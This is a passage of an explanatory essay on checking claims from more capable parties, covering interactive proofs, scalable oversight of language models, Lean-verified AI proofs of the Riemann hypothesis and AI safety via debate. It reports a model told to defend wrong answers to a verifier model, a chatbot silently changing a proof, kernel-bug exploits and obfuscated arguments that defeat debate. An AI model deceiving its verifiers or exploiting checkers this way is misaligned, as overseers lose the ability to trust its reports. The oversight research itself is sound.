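The verifier tosses a coin for each column to get a list t of zeros and ones. He multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times t. If C is correct, the two always match. Here are the four possibilities for the false C:

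| t | B times t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Does the error show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

The error shows in two cases out of four. For larger matrices, the chance of catching an error is also at least half. Suppose a number in the last column is wrong, and the verifier has tossed the coins for all the other columns. The last coin can come up 0 or 1, and the two outcomes give different values for the discrepancy in that row, so at most one of those values can be zero.

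Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes at most 3 million, because the verifier only has to multiply a matrix by a list of 1,000 numbers three times. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million, or 6 percent of the work of multiplying the matrices, and a wrong product has less than a one in a million chance of passing them all. Faster methods of multiplying large matrices still take much longer than one round of the check.

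The prover must hand over C before the verifier tosses his coins. If she knew that t would be (1, 1), she could change the first row of C to (20, 21), which also adds up to 41.

### How much a verifier can check

In December 1989 Adi Shamir proved the theorem IP = PSPACE. It says that a verifier who can ask questions and toss coins can check in polynomial time exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory (Mittmann 2006, *IP = PSPACE*). Settling such a claim might take the computer an extremely long time, because it can reuse its memory. One example is the claim that a player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

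Shamir's proof turns logic into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. A long logical claim can become a claim about the total of some formula over a huge number of cases. The verifier can't add all the cases, so he asks the prover for a short formula that shows how the total depends on one variable. He checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the total she claimed. Then he picks a random number for that variable and asks her to defend the value her formula gives there. If the total was false, a formula that passes his check must be wrong. A wrong formula of this kind matches the right one at only a few numbers, so she will almost certainly have to defend another false value in the next round. Once the verifier has fixed every variable, he can calculate the final value himself and see whether hers is false.

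In the simplest version, a liar's chance of escaping is at most 3 in 10 million when there are 100 variables, the short formulas contain no power above a cube, and the checker has a billion numbers to choose from. Shamir's full theorem needs extra steps to keep the formulas short.

The result surprised people. *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, says that findings in 1987 had suggested interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, find it surprising that a verifier who asks random questions can check as much as a clever opponent could in a game against the prover. One might have expected only someone as clever as the prover to find the weak point in her case.

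### Why ordinary spot checks fail

Freivalds' verifier could instead recalculate a random sample of the numbers in C. But if only one of the million numbers in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is wrong, the verifier would have to recalculate 950,000 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. Five rounds of Freivalds' check would detect the error with a probability of at least 96 percent.

A person who reviews a conference schedule has the same difficulty. Suppose the schedule has to meet 20 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once, and it violates one of them. A reviewer who checks ten requirements at random has an even chance of finding the violation. To have a 95 percent chance, he has to check 19, or make 59 random draws if he may draw the same requirement more than once.

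Random inspections worked well against the mechanic who billed for unnecessary work on one job in ten, because there were many bad jobs to find, but they are likely to miss a single error that makes a whole claim false. Good protocols solve this problem by spreading an error so that most possible checks would reveal it.

Polynomials, which are formulas such as 3x² + x + 5, are a common way to do this. Suppose two people want to know whether they have the same list of 20 numbers. Each finds the polynomial with no power above 19 whose values at 1 through 20 are the numbers on their list, in order. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 19 points. So if the lists differ in even one place, the two people will notice a difference at least 98 percent of the time when they compare their polynomials' values at a point chosen at random from 1,000.

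### When the verifier makes mistakes

All these protocols assume that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, drop this assumption. Their prover is a language model and their verifier is a person with limited time and attention. The review goes as follows:

1. The reviewer fixes the claim and starts with an evidence value of 1.
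2. In each round, he asks the model for some detail and checks it.
3. If the check fails, he rejects the claim.
4. If it passes, he divides the evidence value by the highest probability with which a false claim could have passed that check.
5. He accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk he will take of accepting a false claim. If he runs out of rounds first, he rejects it.

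The probability in step 4 has to allow for the reviewer's mistakes. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes when he does the check correctly, and let c be the lowest probability that he does it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that he gets wrong, so its chance of passing is:

1 − c(1 − q)

For Freivalds' check, q is 1/2. If the reviewer is 99 percent reliable, a false claim passes with probability at most 0.505, so each pass multiplies the evidence value by about 1.98. To keep the risk at 5 percent, the evidence value has to reach 20, which takes five passes.

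Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The first is that the reviewer will accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. This is because, when the claim is false, the evidence value behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and can never bet at better than fair odds. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20.

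The second theorem gives a minimum chance that a true claim passes the whole review. A true claim passes a check when the model answers adequately and the reviewer checks the answer correctly, so its chance of passing every check is at least the product of these probabilities across all the checks. If both go right 98 percent of the time, a true claim will survive five checks about 90 percent of the time, but it may survive 50 checks only 36 percent of the time. Extra checks therefore protect the reviewer from false claims but risk rejecting true ones, and they leave him less time for each check.

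Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a reviewer who has to check the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. He wants to accept a wrong product at most 5 percent of the time and a correct one at least 90 percent of the time. Their formulas give these results:

| Type of review | Chance of accepting a wrong product, at most | Chance of accepting a correct product, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices directly | 6.2% | 93.8% |
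| Four random checks | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| Six random checks | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Only five checks meet both targets. Multiplying the matrices directly would be a perfect test if the reviewer never made a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues assume a 6.2 percent chance that he will. The result of the comparison depends on this assumption. When they halve the mental effort they assume direct multiplication takes, it meets both targets too.

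The method is impractical for the other example, a ten-session conference with 100 requirements. If the reviewer is 90 percent reliable and checks one randomly chosen requirement per round, the schedule must pass 332 rounds to get the risk down to 5 percent. Over that many rounds, he would almost certainly fail a schedule with no conflicts by mistake, so he would do better to go through the whole list once, carefully.

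Nobody has yet tested whether people can do these checks as reliably as the examples assume. Zhang and colleagues cite discouraging 2020 experiments by Saunders and others, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their judgments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Language models as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model acted as the verifier. The prover answered a question and listed supporting claims, and the verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge whatever looked weakest. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that supplied 513 multiple-choice questions.

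The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer without the prover changing it. The last column gives the likelihood ratio of being accepted.

| Prover and verifier | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 12 |
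| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |

Haiku's approval was useful evidence on GPQA Diamond but worthless on the harder test. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which first reported these runs, attributes this to Haiku's lack of knowledge. A verifier that doesn't know a subject can miss a flawed argument or reject a sound one.

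In another experiment, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6 percent of them. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two ways of cheating. Haiku had no prescribed checks to follow, so the theorems don't limit how often a model better at deception could fool it.

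### A few human judgments

Many claims depend on human judgment. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract written by a language model. Having an expert judge every passage of each contract used in training would be too expensive. Some earlier proposals have two models argue against each other, but they work only if one of the models is truthful. Chen and colleagues wanted a method that works with a single model, which may be dishonest.

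Shamir's method doesn't carry over, because it requires a full mathematical description of the calculation, and nobody can write one for an expert's judgment. Chen and colleagues instead treat the expert as a black box that answers questions. Their protocols work if the final result is robust, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the expert's answers changed. One version has three steps:

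1. The prover lists the answers the expert would give to every question. She sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so that she can't change it later without his noticing.
2. She proves, by an existing protocol, that her result follows from the answers on the list.
3. The verifier picks some of the questions at random, has her reveal her answers, and asks the expert the same questions.

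Suppose changing up to 1 percent of the answers would not change the result. If the prover's result is false, more than 1 percent of the answers on her list must be wrong. The expert then has about an 87 percent chance of catching at least one wrong answer after 200 questions, and a more than 99 percent chance after 500, whether the list has 10,000 answers or a million.

Spot checks work here because the prover can't change the result with just one lie. Where one lie is enough, the verifier has to check everything, and Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol can handle every calculation of this kind. This is a serious limitation for contracts, which one bad clause can ruin. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy may make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That would help with careless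 experts, but if five people judged each of 10,000 clauses, a prover could still hide one bad clause by falsifying only 3 of the 50,000 answers. Spot checks are better suited to claims about a whole collection, such as that most of 10,000 customer complaints are justified, provided the true proportion isn't close to half.

The protocol also treats the expert's answers as correct by definition, so if experts share a bias, it will approve the same false claims they would.

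*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work this kind of check takes when the claim comes from an AI system. The verifier saves the model's state, asks it a question, and restores the saved state before asking another, so the model can't fit its answers to earlier ones. This can't be done with a person. In a small experiment, a program that recognizes handwritten digits stood in for the expert. The verifier consulted it about 76 times, while the largest calculation would have needed 67 million consultations. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

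### Claims that are hard to test this way

All of these protocols require the two sides to agree on a claim that is definitely true or false. Mathematical statements are precise enough, though the prover can often write a formal proof for a computer to check instead of answering questions. "The operation will help" isn't precise enough until someone specifies how much it will help, how soon and compared with what. Zhang and colleagues warn that a check applies only to the precise version of a claim, which may not match what the speaker meant. Checking that a model has quoted a source correctly also doesn't show that the source is right.

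A patient can sometimes test part of what an expert tells her. If a radiologist says that two scans show different conditions, she can hide the labels and show him the scans repeatedly in random order, as Victor did with the balls. If he identifies them correctly every time, he can see some difference between them. But the difference might have nothing to do with either condition, and the test can't show that his diagnoses are correct or that she needs an operation.

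The verifier must also know the highest probability that a false claim will pass, whatever the prover does. Victor gets this number from his coin, and Freivalds' verifier gets it from arithmetic. An average success rate isn't enough, because a judge who prefers long answers may be right about most of the answers she sees and still accept every false answer from a prover who exploits her preference. The patient can question her surgeon closely, but she doesn't know how often a surgeon who was wrong would reply just as well.

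## Computer-checked proofs that people cannot read

A mathematician, unlike a surgeon, can often put her case into a form that a machine can check. The result, called a certificate, accompanies the claim, and a simple procedure can check it without any information about how it was found. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not prime. A skeptic who divided it by each prime in turn would find a factor only on the 23rd try. If the claim comes with the equation 83 × 97 = 8,051, the skeptic can confirm it with one multiplication. Unlike an interactive proof, a certificate requires no questions or coin tosses, and anyone can check it again later.

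A formal proof is a certificate for a theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Formal proofs are usually much longer than ordinary proofs because they can't leave out steps that an expert could fill in. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and is about 500,000 lines long. AI systems can produce formal proofs much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is 13 million lines long and took 11 days to produce.

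Mathematicians most often write formal proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can use.

In Lean, a statement works like a specification, and a proof is an expression that meets it. Suppose the library contains the theorem that the square of any even number is even. To prove that 4² is even, an author applies this theorem to the number 4 and to a proof that 4 is even. A small program called the kernel then checks that the supplied proof proves what the theorem requires, and that the result is the statement to be proved. If the author supplied a proof that 6 is even instead, the kernel would reject the result. It checks millions of such steps in the same way, whoever wrote them.

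The rest of Lean helps authors write proofs, and mistakes there shouldn't matter as long as the kernel rejects invalid proofs. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true can therefore skip the proof, but they have to trust the kernel and understand the statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

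On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the conjecture to a larger family of functions. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

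Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on his blog, Xena. He listed four questions that people should ask about Lean code, particularly if an AI system wrote it. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement means what people think it means. He gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the example is false. An expert would notice this quickly, but some statements rest on thousands of lines of definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a statement that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted,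 and Alpöge only had to prove it.

Next, someone has to compile the code, which means running Lean on all of it to check for errors. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Alpöge's proof took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Dozens of people had nevertheless reported compiling it by the time of the joint statement, and their copies of Lean all exported the same raw proof.

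Code can compile and still prove something other than the intended theorem. For instance, it might redefine an important term so that a line that looks like the Riemann hypothesis becomes trivial. The communities therefore wrote the statement in a separate file, using only Mathlib's definitions. Two independent tools compared that statement with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and the two matched.

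Finally, Buzzard asks whether the proof exploits a bug in the kernel. The communities checked the exported proof, which contains only data, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people wrote in different programming languages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also reports running his own checks on university servers. He found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an extra assumption. An independent checker called nanoda then examined the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems and found no errors.

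### A checker with its own proof

A verifier using Freivalds' test can calculate how often a wrong product will pass, but nobody can calculate the chance that a kernel has an undiscovered bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, therefore wanted a checker with a proof of its own reliability. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes how this led to con-leche, one of the programs that checked Alpöge's proof.

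As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This means people can interpret the objects in a Lean proof as sets in a way that makes the theorems true. Since 0 = 1 is false in such a model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians believe.

The guarantee covers con-leche's source code, but a compiler has to turn that code into a working program, and the compiler may have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the new version, con-ron, follows the same method. The two programs rely on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

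Claude wrote con-leche and its proof, under Breitner's close supervision, so models from one family helped produce both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a program that checked it. This is less worrying because con-leche was not the only checker. Lean's official kernel had checked con-leche's own proof, and both that kernel and nanoda, written by the programmer Chris Bailey, accepted Alpöge's proof directly.

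The checks soon became much easier to repeat. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can compile it in one or two hours. Rubinstein found that all six kernels in Lean's strictest test accepted it too.

### Code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of which came with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error. Having Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, because, as Buzzard points out, the code sometimes covers only part of the paper. He counts 290 theorems that came with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture in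 algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code did more, so readers would be misled only if they assumed that any Lean code covers a paper's main result.

The formal statement can also look right and be subtly wrong. Course notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk". Karazoupis (2026) constructed an example in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, using Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the primes add up to the number with a condition on the difference between their sum and the number. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 6 − 20 comes out as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the condition for 20 and for every other even number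 from 6 upwards. Of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis tested, only 6 is the sum of 3 and 3. All six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

Someone who knows Lean could find this trick by carefully reading the statement alone, but that becomes harder as the number of definitions grows. The AI company Axiom recently produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof rules out a false statement, but Karazoupis's example shows that a statement that doesn't express the intended theorem can still be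 true and easy to prove.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that Lean's check of the code does not extend to the readable paper that accompanies it, though people may assume it does. They gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked for a Lean version, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without noting the change. The resulting Lean proof was valid even though the written proof was still wrong.

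Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean version uses five, so its result is weaker, and its proof is also different. Another bound differs between the two versions, as does the argument for it.

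They accept that the Lean code proves the main theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. The mismatch would matter to a mathematician who wanted to use the four-derivative bound in new work, because the Lean check gives her no reason to trust that step.

### Bugs in the kernel

A bug in the kernel is more serious because it could let through a proof of any statement, including a false one. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had failed to check part of one kind of nested definition. Three days later, another researcher used the same bug to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The Lean team had a fix ready within an hour of his report.

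A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof. It checked the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in nanoda let the proof through. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmer had copied the kernel's approach to these definitions, so its agreement would have added little evidence that the proof was correct.

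Paulson, a critic of Lean's design, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported several such cases. An AI system at OpenAI had helped find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them.

A stronger prover can search for proofs that pass every checker it knows about, so agreement between checkers is weaker evidence against deliberate cheating than against honest mistakes. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives different advice depending on whether the proof comes from you, someone you trust or someone trying to trick you. Breitner hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to. The Collatz proof shows that such an exploit is possible, which makes con-leche's guarantee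 more valuable than agreement from another ordinary checker.

The screen may mislead even when the kernel works. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) showed Lean displaying blue check marks beside a few meaningless lines. The fault was in how Lean split up text, and its developers have since fixed it. Breitner and his colleagues recommend exporting a proof and running several separate checkers on it, rather than relying on the author's screen.

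### A proof that people could read

On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had been reading the draft for months, and that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had told him of problems they had found in the proof with the help of AI models.

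Specialists could read Masullo's argument but still couldn't easily establish whether it was right. One wrong step can ruin a long proof, and a reader who finds no mistake may have missed one. AI models can help because a reported mistake is much easier to check than the whole proof. If a model reports a mistake on page 600, a specialist can look at that step. She learns less if the model finds nothing wrong, because she doesn't know how many mistakes it misses.

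### Knowledge or an appeal to authority

The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay for Proofs and Prompts, he defends Descartes's method of accepting nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. By this standard, Friedman doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself.

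Friedman borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Anyone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture one that crosses it three times. They fail, and the failure convinces them. Friedman thinks Lean mechanizes this kind of skepticism, but the person who receives the certificate doesn't experience trying to refute the claim.

People who accept the proof rely on authority to different degrees. A newspaper reader who has seen only the joint statement is trusting the people who ran the checks, so her evidence is indirect. Rubinstein ran the checks himself, so he relies on programs, much as a scientist relies on a thermometer. Neither has followed the argument, but they don't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. That puts them in a much better position than the patient, who has to trust a surgeon who knows more than she does and may have something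 to gain.

Yudkowsky argued that a good argument makes its author's reputation irrelevant, but only to listeners who can assess it. A proof checker's kernel can do part of that assessment for listeners who cannot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the checkers would have returned the same result for the same file from anyone.

Friedman's standard is also stricter than the one mathematicians usually apply. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), also from Proofs and Prompts, the Google DeepMind researcher Timothy Nguyen mentions the original classification of finite simple groups. Its proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, so anyone who relies on it is trusting other people. If that can count as knowledge, so can belief in a theorem whose proof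 has passed several independent checkers, one of which has itself been proved sound. Friedman is right that someone can believe the theorem on this basis without seeing why it is true.

### Knowing that it is true and understanding why

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish logical proofs, which a mechanical procedure can check, from intelligible proofs, whose ideas people can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could write an enormous logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas that made the theorem true. AI systems can now provide certainty that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why. The opposite happened before AI, when mathematicians announced deep insights without complete proofs.

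*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". A result about the Euler equations for fluids is first because it has a readable proof. A Navier–Stokes result is second because its strategy is broadly clear but its paper needs more work, and the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is last. All three have Lean proofs, so the ranking reflects how well people understand the results rather than how likely they are to be true.

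People have begun to understand the Riemann proof. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original code, and the rest builds the mathematical tools it needs. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

Many users need to know only that a theorem is true. For example, a well-known test for whether a number is prime is guaranteed to work quickly if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, and a programmer can now rely on that result without knowing why it is true.

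Mathematicians usually want more than a verified proof. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight because people could rarely find one without it. It becomes weaker evidence once there is another way to get it, as the mechanics' certificate did after somebody sold the exam questions.

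Earlier that month, Tao (2026) had used the Navier–Stokes problem as an example. Engineers and weather forecasters already simulate fluids well, so a yes-or-no answer would change little for them. Mathematicians valued the problem largely for the ideas they expected to discover while solving it, and Tao feared that an AI-generated solution could make it less useful as a source of further advances.

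## Setting one expert against another

Nobody can write a formal proof that an operation will help a patient, but another surgeon may be able to point out what is wrong with the claim, and an objection is often easier to follow than to think of. In a debate, two strong parties argue and a weaker judge decides between them. A patient who watches two surgeons argue can't be sure that the better debater is the better surgeon. Researchers who study debate look for rules under which the party telling the truth will usually win.

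In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because Alice has a reason to mention it.

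The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In more detail, the reasoning is:

1. If one agent says something false, the other can find the flaw.
2. The agents can narrow their disagreement to a point that the judge can decide correctly.
3. Each agent wants to win, and only one can, so neither will let the other's lie pass.
4. A liar will therefore usually lose to an honest opponent of equal ability.
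5. Agents trained to win will therefore learn to tell the truth, and the judge can rely on the winner.

Irving and colleagues would make the agents equally able by having the same model play both sides.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues illustrate how the narrowing could work with a dispute over the number of primes in a large range. In a small version, Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The judge can add and check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 16. In each round, Alice says how many of her primes are in each half of the range, and Bob challenges one half.

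| Range in dispute | Alice's total | How she splits it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1 to 8, 3 in 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9 to 12, 2 in 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13 to 14, 1 in 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. If her total is false, at least one of the two numbers she splits it into must also be false, so Bob can always challenge one. If she had told the truth, all his challenges would have failed. The judge sees only a tiny part of the argument, the part Bob considered weakest. A range of a billion numbers would take only 30 rounds.

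This method can settle very hard questions. Without help, a judge can settle only questions that are easy to answer. If one agent gives her a certificate, she can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, and each further turn can extend her reach. Suppose Alice argues that the answer to a question q is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when:

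there is an x₁ such that, for every x₂, there is an x₃ such that … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = yes

In a debate, Alice makes the odd-numbered statements, her opponent Bob makes the even-numbered ones, and a judge gives the verdict. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfect play leads to the right answer in a polynomial number of turns. Shamir's verifier can handle the same class of problems by questioning a single prover, but it needs coin tosses, which the debate judge does not.

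Irving and colleagues also tried a debate between two programs about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge, another program, saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it identified 59.4 percent of the digits. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to name its wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won 74.4 percent of the time, because the liar could switch digits to suit the pixels.

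### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could expose Alice because he knew how many primes were in each half of the range. The PSPACE theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power, so they always know such facts. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe what happened when people debated physics problems. They had found remedies for several of the tricks debaters could use. One was to say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the agent when it makes the statement and let the opponent question the copy, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since. But they had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain a flaw that neither side can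 find.

Their simplest illustration uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice says the number is prime because it has no factors below some point X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and that could take longer than anyone can wait. If he challenges one and Alice splits that range in the same way, he faces the same problem again. He will almost certainly end up challenging a range with no factors in it.

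Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would cause trouble in practice, because Bob might be able to explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to expose. To build one, a dishonest debater keeps adding sub-claims that an honest debater might make and that would support the false answer. Each should have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. He doesn't need to know which are false, so he can't reveal the flaw under questioning.

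The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because many honest ones are long too. Random checks won't help her much either, because she would have to check nearly every step to be fairly sure of finding a single flaw, as with one wrong number in a large matrix.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may work only for arguments short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They think many important decisions depend on arguments that are neither. Long experience often justifies experts in being 90 percent sure of something, even though they couldn't write out an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step.

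### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

An earlier protocol, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), lets an honest debater with limited computing power win, but it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own calculation was short.

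Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to keep the debate short without requiring anyone to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover, and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely each answer is to be right.
2. Alice breaks her argument into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
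4. Alice picks one sub-claim to examine further. She can say that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that sub-claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong. His earlier estimates are judged against his later ones, and his last estimate against the person's verdict.

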